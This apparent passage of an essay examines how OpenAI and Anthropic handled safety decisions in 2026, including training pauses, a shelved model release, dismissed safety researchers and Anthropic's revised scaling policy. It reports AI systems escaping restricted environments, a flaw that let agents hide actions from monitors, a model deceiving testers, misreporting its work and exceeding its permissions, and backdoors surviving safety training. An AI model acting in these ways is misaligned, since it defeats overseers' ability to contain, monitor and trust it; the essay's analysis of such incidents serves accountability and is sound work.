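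More recent rules cover training as well as release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document why a large training run is safe before they continue it. The proposal is modelled on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that engineers use in industries such as aviation, though OpenAI treats that standard of rigour as an aspiration. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate protections for research, for use by OpenAI's own staff and for public release. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, describes one of these protections, a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though someone at OpenAI still has to give that order.

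### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI gave that order, or something like it, more than once in 2026. In August the company said it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the Preparedness Framework.

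OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that rating on 1 September. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers, with extra safeguards. The August pause gave OpenAI time to improve protections, but it did not lead the company to give up the model.

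OpenAI's next pause came after a research model in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, reached a public chatbot on 20 September through a flaw in the system that looks up web addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

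That pause lasted 11 days. During it, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that a lot of web software relies on. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review described in the same article, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

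Both pauses delayed OpenAI in a close race, which is to the credit of the people who built the monitoring and those who acted on it. But both came after agents had escaped. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* relays a *New York Times* report that employees had worried about security protocols and model monitoring before some of the agents escaped, and had raised such concerns with executives. Staff warnings alone had not led to fixes that prevented the escapes.

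### Who stopped GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update it had planned to launch in October. Most of the public evidence comes from what Jain told the *Wall Street Journal*. In alignment tests, the model deceived people more than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also overstepped its instructions, continuing without asking the user's permission and sometimes trying to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

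According to Jain, the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard, but a model that persists through obstacles may also treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done.

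The reports don't say who made the decision. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* attributes the safety concerns to researchers who tested the model. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release, so most likely the testers reported poor results, Jain's team recommended against release and senior management agreed. The Safety and Security Committee could have stepped in, but no public evidence suggests that it had to.

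The effect of outside pressure is harder to isolate. OpenAI had had a series of embarrassing incidents that summer, including one in which an experimental model got into an Australian health database. Two weeks earlier, Altman had endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, and a release that went wrong would have made him look foolish. But no government is known to have ordered OpenAI to hold the model back, and the company's own tests found the faults Jain described. I suspect OpenAI held the model back because of the test results, and that the summer's incidents made managers readier to act on them.

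This is the best evidence in OpenAI's record that insiders can stop something. Staff found a safety problem and the company changed its plans, despite having a commercial reason to go ahead. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic. The case is weaker because an agent that exceeds its instructions and then lies about its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and a business customer would not want it near its files. The decision would be stronger evidence if the model had been safe enough to please customers but still dangerous to everyone else.

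Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but finds it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one to decide. He objects that a private firm made a "seemingly unilateral" judgement about a risk to the public while it had a strong financial incentive to get the answer wrong. Even if OpenAI keeps choosing well, Anthropic may take advantage of the delay, and Google, Meta and Musk's company have a reason to rush out their own models. He also doubts that OpenAI has earned this much trust, because it apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials about the health data.

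An OpenAI employee could reply that no regulator had the staff or access to run these tests, so without the insiders nobody would have caught the problem in time. That's a good argument for employing capable testers, but it doesn't justify letting the company ignore them. Under Jackson's proposed legal framework, governments would assess models before release and could use the same test results.

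The decision was also narrower than the headlines suggested. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, although the UK's AI Security Institute reported the same day that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models released to users, which suggests a lower bar for models used internally. But the escape on 20 September involved a research model that the public had never used, and cancelling a release does not contain such a model.

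OpenAI had always planned to build later versions on the same base model. On 17 November, less than two months after scrapping 6.1 and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI advertised the model as better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI itself set the standard that 6.1 failed to meet and decided that 6.2 was ready, though it may have fixed the faults in seven weeks.

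### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Three days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak worked on safety, and the other two worked on alignment. All three had contributed to a 2025 paper on models' chains of thought. The paper, which Korbak and Balesni co-led, argued that these working notes give people a rare view of how AI agents make decisions and that developers should preserve it. A lab could lose that view by building models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down. The researchers and the company disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

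The researchers say they had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which he says managers told him they were firing him for how he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had written a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read, and he says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist.

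Wang says OpenAI gave her yet another reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", as quoted in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

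OpenAI denies this. Its research leaders said on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and they agreed with the three researchers that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable. They did not say what the breach was, because they generally keep employment matters private. A spokeswoman later told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself.

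*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Journal* report reprinted in Hindustan Times, traces the dismissals to a leak inquiry. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the story "confused", and within weeks the company began looking for its source. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and had the three unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the *Journal* presents no evidence that any of the three did.

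Some of the apparent contradictions may come from Greenblatt's two roles. METR had hired him as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal. A complaint about how Korbak communicated with METR and a complaint about unapproved channels could therefore refer to the same messages.

OpenAI had real secrets to protect. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* notes that only weeks before the firings, the authorities had arrested a man accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Even Anthropic tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR, because of the risk of leaks. But a model's architecture largely determines whether people can read its reasoning, so a researcher who wants to warn an outside expert that a new design is dangerous has to discuss what the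 company most wants to keep secret.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the stated reasons looked like pretexts, because they were weak and different for each person. That suspicion is fair, but a company afraid of leaks might also have singled out the employees with the most outside contacts. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that part of Balesni hopes it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep". The public evidence isn't enough to show which explanation is right. The motive may not matter much to the researchers' remaining colleagues, since either way three people whose work involved outside experts lost their jobs without a written explanation.

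Wiblin also argues that staff pressure works because labs fear losing talent. The 2023 revolt supports him, but nearly the whole workforce took part. The three researchers had access to senior people, and Balesni had discussed his proposal with a board member, but they had no way to make OpenAI adopt it or to keep their own jobs.

They feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR, but on 16 November the company signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may get access to source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI linked the programme to a voluntary accord it signed at the White House in September.

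In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but says the programme falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo, for example, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, so an employee's word alone won't be enough to warn the public through Apollo.

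## Anthropic: founding a lab in order to influence the others

Amodei had tried to make OpenAI more cautious from the inside and, by Scott Alexander's account, had usually lost. In 2021 he and six colleagues started Anthropic. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* reports that all seven had worked at OpenAI, often in senior posts, and said they wanted to build a company around safety from the beginning. Amodei was now chief executive, so they no longer had to persuade one, but they needed a way to influence companies where none of them worked.

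### The race to the top

Amodei gives the fullest account of the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed, because developers can make it much larger or smaller by how they train, test and guard their models. A careful company could publish safety techniques for others to use. Its good practices would attract talented people, and other companies would have to match those practices to compete for them. Its published analyses of risk would help outsiders oversee the industry. If he is right, the total risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

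Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but the argument has several steps, and there is some evidence about each.

Leaving OpenAI made sense only if the founders could do more good outside it than inside. When they left, OpenAI lost some of the people most willing to argue with its leadership. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, the directors reportedly asked Amodei to take over and merge the two companies, and he declined. He might have failed as badly as the board did, but it was a chance to run the company he had once tried to change. Leaving would look like a mistake if OpenAI had become more reckless because his group was gone. The resignations of 2024 are consistent with that, but OpenAI had recruited other committed safety researchers in the meantime, and they lost their arguments too.

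They also had to stay near the frontier, partly for scientific reasons. In 2023 Vox's reporter watched Hubinger plan an experiment with a version of Claude, Anthropic's model. The team would give it a secret goal, such as using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and see whether standard training removed it. In related work published in January 2024, Hubinger and his colleagues found that safety training often failed to remove hidden behaviour they had planted, and that the behaviour persisted most in the largest models. A lab with only small models might have missed that. But the experiment needed only a capable model, not the best in the world, and outside researchers can now run similar tests on open-weight models. The research therefore supports giving safety researchers access to strong models more than it supports competing to build the strongest.

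The other reason for staying near the frontier is influence. Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, though he says a company in second place still has some effect. He also admits that being ahead accelerates the whole field. So Anthropic's position helps only if its example does more good than the extra speed does harm, and nobody has a way to measure either.

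Careful practice then had to be compatible with commercial success. Anthropic has succeeded commercially. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reports that its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, and by the end of November 2026 investors valued the company at around $1.3 trillion. How cautious it has been is more contested. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed reasons to doubt that Anthropic still differed from its competitors, including an in-house chip team and deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had disadvantaged the company. He said it had filtered biological information very aggressively, refused to sell to companies based in China, fought the Pentagon over its contract terms and delayed Mythos, its most capable model.

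Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company into several of them. The best example in Amodei's favour is Mythos. Mowshowitz says Anthropic held the model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. If so, the company waited despite a commercial reason to go ahead, and still prospered. *Same Song, New Ticker*, by Tech Trenches, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, so the precaution was imperfect.

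### What the others copied

The founders cared most about the last step. If it works, rivals should adopt a practice after Anthropic does, even though it burdens them in some way and they had no other reason to adopt it.

Anthropic's best-known influence on other labs is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls it the first framework of its kind and says other leading companies followed with their own. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in May 2024. The order of events supports Amodei, but governments were also pushing for such policies. The British government asked the labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the follow-up summit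 in Seoul, companies pledged to write such frameworks. Anthropic probably supplied the template, but it's harder to say whether its rivals would have written frameworks without it.

The use of embedded evaluators spread faster. Altman soon matched the commitment Amodei made in September 2026, and OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators two months later. Even here, Anthropic's example was only one cause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman said slowing the frontier had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. The company had also just been through the Hugging Face incident. Musk backed Amodei too, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his reply, "Dario is right", named no policy.

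Mowshowitz found OpenAI's agreements weaker than Altman's pledge, and he says Anthropic has fallen short too, because both companies have trade secrets to protect. He also worries about the messages that Amodei asks recruits to send to the companies they turned down. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may give whatever reasons they think the company wants to hear, which would leave the rival with a false idea of what matters to talented people. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

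Legislators have followed Anthropic's example to some extent. In 2025 and early 2026 Anthropic supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents, and Amodei says the company helped pass them. Disclosure was the easiest of Anthropic's own practices for legislators to require. The company later drafted a bill that would have overridden some state rules, so its influence on legislators is less straightforward than it appears from its early record.

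The labs have also adopted similar escape clauses. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic made its promise to pause depend on what competitors were doing.

### From a promise to pause to a promise with conditions

The original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined degrees of dangerous capability and, for each, a set of protections called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic assigned its models of the time to ASL-2. If tests showed that a model had reached the next degree of danger, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon, the company needed ASL-3 protections against theft and misuse. The policy committed Anthropic to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded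 its ability to comply with the safety procedures, with no exception if a rival carried on.

That promise had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic used its ASL-3 protections for the first time, releasing Claude Opus 4 under them after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. But the company had already loosened another part of the policy. In 2023 it had committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would warn of the next level of danger. Obsolete found that the policy in force in May 2025 had broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked those detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF that few people would read.

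The bigger change came on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0. Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. If it has one, it promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or loses the lead.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what all the frontier developers do. If the most careful developer stops while the others continue, it loses its influence and the world may be no safer. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that a board member preferred a flexible response to binding commitments, and that both Amodei and Hassabis had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without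 help from regulators.

This argument is reasonable, and it is also the central premise of the case for government restraint. Anthropic set out to show that a careful company could lead its rivals to be careful too. Two and a half years after making its most important promise, it rewrote that promise because its rivals had not followed its example closely enough.

In Calvin's reading, the company has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Other critics gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it was forced to break the old promise, but thought that people had relied on that promise and that the next one would be harder to believe. A defender could reply that the policy was also meant as a trial run for regulation. If several labs adopt a precaution, legislators can more easily require it, even if each lab reserves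 the right to change its mind. That defence works for safeguards that the labs keep using, but less well for the pause, because the trial showed legislators that a company would withdraw the commitment under competition.

The new condition is also hard to apply. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and it can't see its competitors' unreleased models. In November Amodei argued that a six-week delay was important because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If that's true, version 3.0 is unlikely to require a delay of more than a few months, and in a close race it may require none.

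With the firm trigger gone, the policy depends more on Anthropic's reports on its own risks, and independent reviewers have found faults in them. METR (2026) concluded in May that the first report published under the new version did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the sample and questions were of little use for judging the overall level of risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. Its later review supported that objection. After examining the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, METR said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

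### What Anthropic did alone in 2026

Anthropic still slowed down voluntarily under the rewritten policy. After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during cyber tests, the company said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify rather than "ad hoc decisions", and he said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

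Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, was partly an attempt to provide that. He proposed embedded evaluators, then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with other governments, including China's. Only the evaluators were a unilateral commitment. They would check whether a lab followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries him now. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. With today's models, he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. He also says pacing does not mean halting training.

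On 30 November he announced measures that affect Anthropic's own timetable:

- **Training.** The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most computationally expensive stage of building a model.
- **Release.** It paused the general release of new frontier models while safety and security measures catch up.
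- **Internal use.** After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay, and that he would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, WPXI reports. Scripps News says the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build computing systems that better protect its models from theft. According to Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report on the essay, Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of specialists, was moving more than 100 others, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

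These are useful ways to spend six weeks, but the delay does not stop research. In a footnote that Профиль reports, Amodei says smaller-scale work continues and will recover part of the lost time, though far from all of it. Researchers can test new training methods on small models and apply the best of them in January, so Anthropic will start later but with better methods.

The waiting period is more novel, because it addresses recursive self-improvement directly. For two weeks, staff can study the new model and use it for safety work, including alignment and security, before it starts helping to build its successor. They can still use the previous model for capabilities research, so they lose only the new model's advantage over it during those two weeks. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research, and that nobody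 has said who checks those decisions. A lot of work is both. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and a better research assistant.

The pause on releases keeps new models away from criminals who might use them for cyberattacks, but Anthropic's own researchers can still use them. If the main worry is that AI is speeding up AI research, the use that matters most is inside the company.

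### Twice as fast

METR published the best outside evidence about that use twenty-five days before Amodei's second essay. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

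The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it was very unsure of that number. Models mostly helped by assisting people and made few fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Finishing one task 12 times faster may not speed up research by the same amount, because people may still have to wait for experiments to run.

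METR said the figure might be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low as a guide to the future if models start to automate more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes the unreleased models behind much of this. Anthropic finished training one in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. The company was completing more capable models around the time its chief executive asked the industry to slow down.

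This doesn't prove that he was insincere, since he gave the acceleration as one of his reasons for the request. But the later delay is small compared with the acceleration. Anthropic will lose less than six full weeks of progress. If it is improving its models twice as fast as before, losing all six weeks in a year would only reduce that to about 1.8 times as fast.

METR's finding may also mean that Anthropic's own policy should have been triggered. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that, from her reading, Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold that its policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to tell by how much. He promised a report on where the company stood against the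 policy.

Outsiders will find it difficult to check either of them, because Anthropic used its right to redact the METR report and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other labs how to go faster. The second reason is a good one if the details are as useful as he implies. But it also limits Anthropic's ability to lead by example, because the better it gets at building models, the less it can safely tell others about the risks of how it does so.

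### The stock-market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, between the METR report and Amodei's announcement of the delay. It raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. The listing matters to any claim of costly restraint because the company now has public shareholders who can lose money when it delays a product. It also gave the company a financial reason to look responsible in the weeks around the sale.

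Tech Trenches makes the case for suspicion. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Five weeks later, an essay presented the delay as a safety measure. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic also kept releasing the products customers pay for, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing.

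Some of this evidence favors Anthropic. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, and even Tech Trenches concludes that Anthropic did move something. Amodei also told investors about a cost before they bought the shares, as the head of an honest company would, so he didn't invent the delay after the sale to win applause.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but this is weak evidence that the delay cost the company nothing. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei wrote. Investors may also have decided that six weeks didn't matter much.

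### Does a lab that must lead make the race worse?

Shaya Zarkesh raises a more basic objection in a December 2026 letter, arguing that believing one must stay ahead for the sake of safety speeds up the race and breeds distrust. On this view, the founding argument does damage even when the people who hold it are honest.

The belief that competitors are less careful could speed up the race. A lab that holds it will see each competitor's advance as a danger to the world, as well as to its own revenue, and will hurry to get back in front. The competitors then have a faster rival and hurry too. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy adds to the pressure because it makes being careful conditional on having a lead. The Tribune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, as saying that his colleagues understood the stakes but were "locked in a race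 to get there first" because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

This strategy invites distrust because outsiders see a company's conduct more easily than its motives. A lab that wants to lead for safety's sake buys the same chips and recruits the same researchers as one that wants to lead for profit. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought the company's leaders were sincere. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts their sincerity but argues that if people this worried about AI still build it, they make it seem acceptable for anybody to build it. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's September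 proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

Amodei's November essay, published shortly before Zarkesh's letter, addresses the same worry. He says that a "race to the top" doesn't mean a sprint to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous version, and that a company can set an example without being first. But Calvin's list of complaints includes a comment from Anthropic, made after the labs signed the White House accord in September, that "you can't do safety from second place". If the company believes that, it has a strong reason not to fall behind, despite Amodei's account of the slogan. Amodei adds that stopping would let authoritarian states build AI first, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that he was wrong.

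The November delay is a better answer than anything in the essay, because a lab that felt it had to lead whatever the consequences would not have put off its next model in a race this close. It would be a stronger answer if competitors copied it. On the same day, Altman and Brockman published a statement that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. According to Tech Trenches, they specified no threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

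## How safety researchers justify joining and staying

Anthropic's strategy works only if people who fear powerful AI agree to help build it. Hassabis gave a similar justification for staying at Google, and researchers with far less authority use it too. Philosophers debated a very similar choice half a century ago.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known version comes from Bernard Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). George has finished a doctorate in chemistry but can't find work. His poor health limits the jobs he can do, his wife has to go out to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the research will go on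 without George, and that the job would go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would pursue the work with more zeal. This worry is part of why he wants George to take the job.

Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone, so they would tell George to take the job, which would help his family and slow the weapons research. Williams doubted that this answer was right and thought it certainly wasn't obvious. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what the other chemist does as for what he does himself. Williams called this idea negative responsibility and thought it ignored people's special responsibility for their own actions.

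He also thought it attacked George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the convictions they have built their life around. A utilitarian treats George's opposition to these weapons as one preference among many, which he must drop as soon as another man's plans change the total. Counting George's distress as a reason against taking the job doesn't fix this. If taking the job is right, his distress is a mistake he should get over, so it can't explain why he might be right to refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to stop moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values.

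George would do good by being less productive than his rival, so the lab employee most like him is an engineer who builds more powerful models while hoping they arrive slowly. Joe Rogero, who advises software engineers never to work at a frontier lab, says he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on him not being too good at his job. A safety researcher, by contrast, usually thinks her work is good and hopes to do it better than the next candidate. Her integrity problem is that she belongs to an organisation whose main project she fears, and that her presence may help it.

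### Would someone else do it anyway?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One form of the excuse is that a person's own contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village, each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every villager. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the villagers still go hungry. The excuse is just as weak for an engineer whose work brings a dangerous model forward by an hour.

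At other times people mean that somebody else would do all of the same work if they refused. Someone who judges actions by their consequences has to take this more seriously, because refusing might prevent nothing. In 2014 William MacAskill, a philosopher known for his work on how to do the most good, applied the idea to careers. The difference a person makes by taking a job depends on what would happen if they turned it down, including what their replacement would do. A doctor at a well-staffed hospital saves fewer extra lives than the number of patients she treats would suggest. For the same reason, a banker adds less harm than his bank causes. MacAskill concluded that taking a lucrative job to donate much of the salary can do more good than working for a charity, even if the job is morally controversial.

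The nonprofit he co-founded to give career advice is now less convinced by this argument. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024) points out that someone who gets a job offer will probably do the work better than the next candidate, which is a reason to refuse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent, so an extra recruit adds to the total work done instead of simply displacing somebody. The article concludes that replaceability is usually too hard to model to carry much weight. It also appeals to the common-sense view, which is close to Williams's, that people shouldn't do harmful work themselves even if someone else would do it anyway.

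### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance a lab will one day face a choice where the wrong decision leads to catastrophe. If it does, a worried researcher who joins the lab has a 5% chance of turning that decision from wrong to right, while the person who would otherwise get the job has a 2% chance. Her joining therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points.

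Suppose also that hiring her, rather than the other candidate, adds 0.3 points to the risk because she speeds up the lab's work or makes the lab look more trustworthy. On balance, joining still lowers the risk by 0.3 points. But if the other candidate is nearly as careful and has a 4% chance of changing the decision, the benefit falls to 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2 points. Joining then raises the risk by 0.1 points. She is equally able and sincere in both cases, and she will probably never find out who the other candidate was.

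If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, a change of 0.3 percentage points in its probability amounts to about 24 million lives on average. This is why someone can sensibly take a job in which they will most likely change nothing. It also makes small errors in the estimate serious, and nobody knows how to tell a 2% chance of changing a decision from a 4% chance.

People can also bias these calculations without meaning to. A researcher might assume that the lab would have moved just as fast without her, but still take credit for the whole of her 5% chance. With these numbers, she would claim a benefit of a full percentage point and no harm. If she counts only the harm beyond what her replacement would have caused, she has to count the benefit the same way.

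### What people hope to gain inside

The argument from access requires the least trust in the company. 80,000 Hours says a safety researcher at a frontier lab may have stronger models, more computing power, more information and better collaborators than one outside. For these reasons, it recommends some jobs in alignment, governance, information security and safety policy even if the company as a whole is making things more dangerous. For example, preventing the theft of a powerful model is useful whether or not the company should have built it.

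A researcher who published a list of the arguments on both sides before joining a lab's safety team added that insiders can more easily get their results used. An outsider has to hope that somebody at the lab reads the work, believes it and acts on it, whereas an insider has a manager whose job includes persuading the people responsible for the model. But the researcher also acknowledged that most of the promising approaches to AI safety began outside the labs. A recent example is AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are trying to subvert their users, which Redwood Research pioneered.

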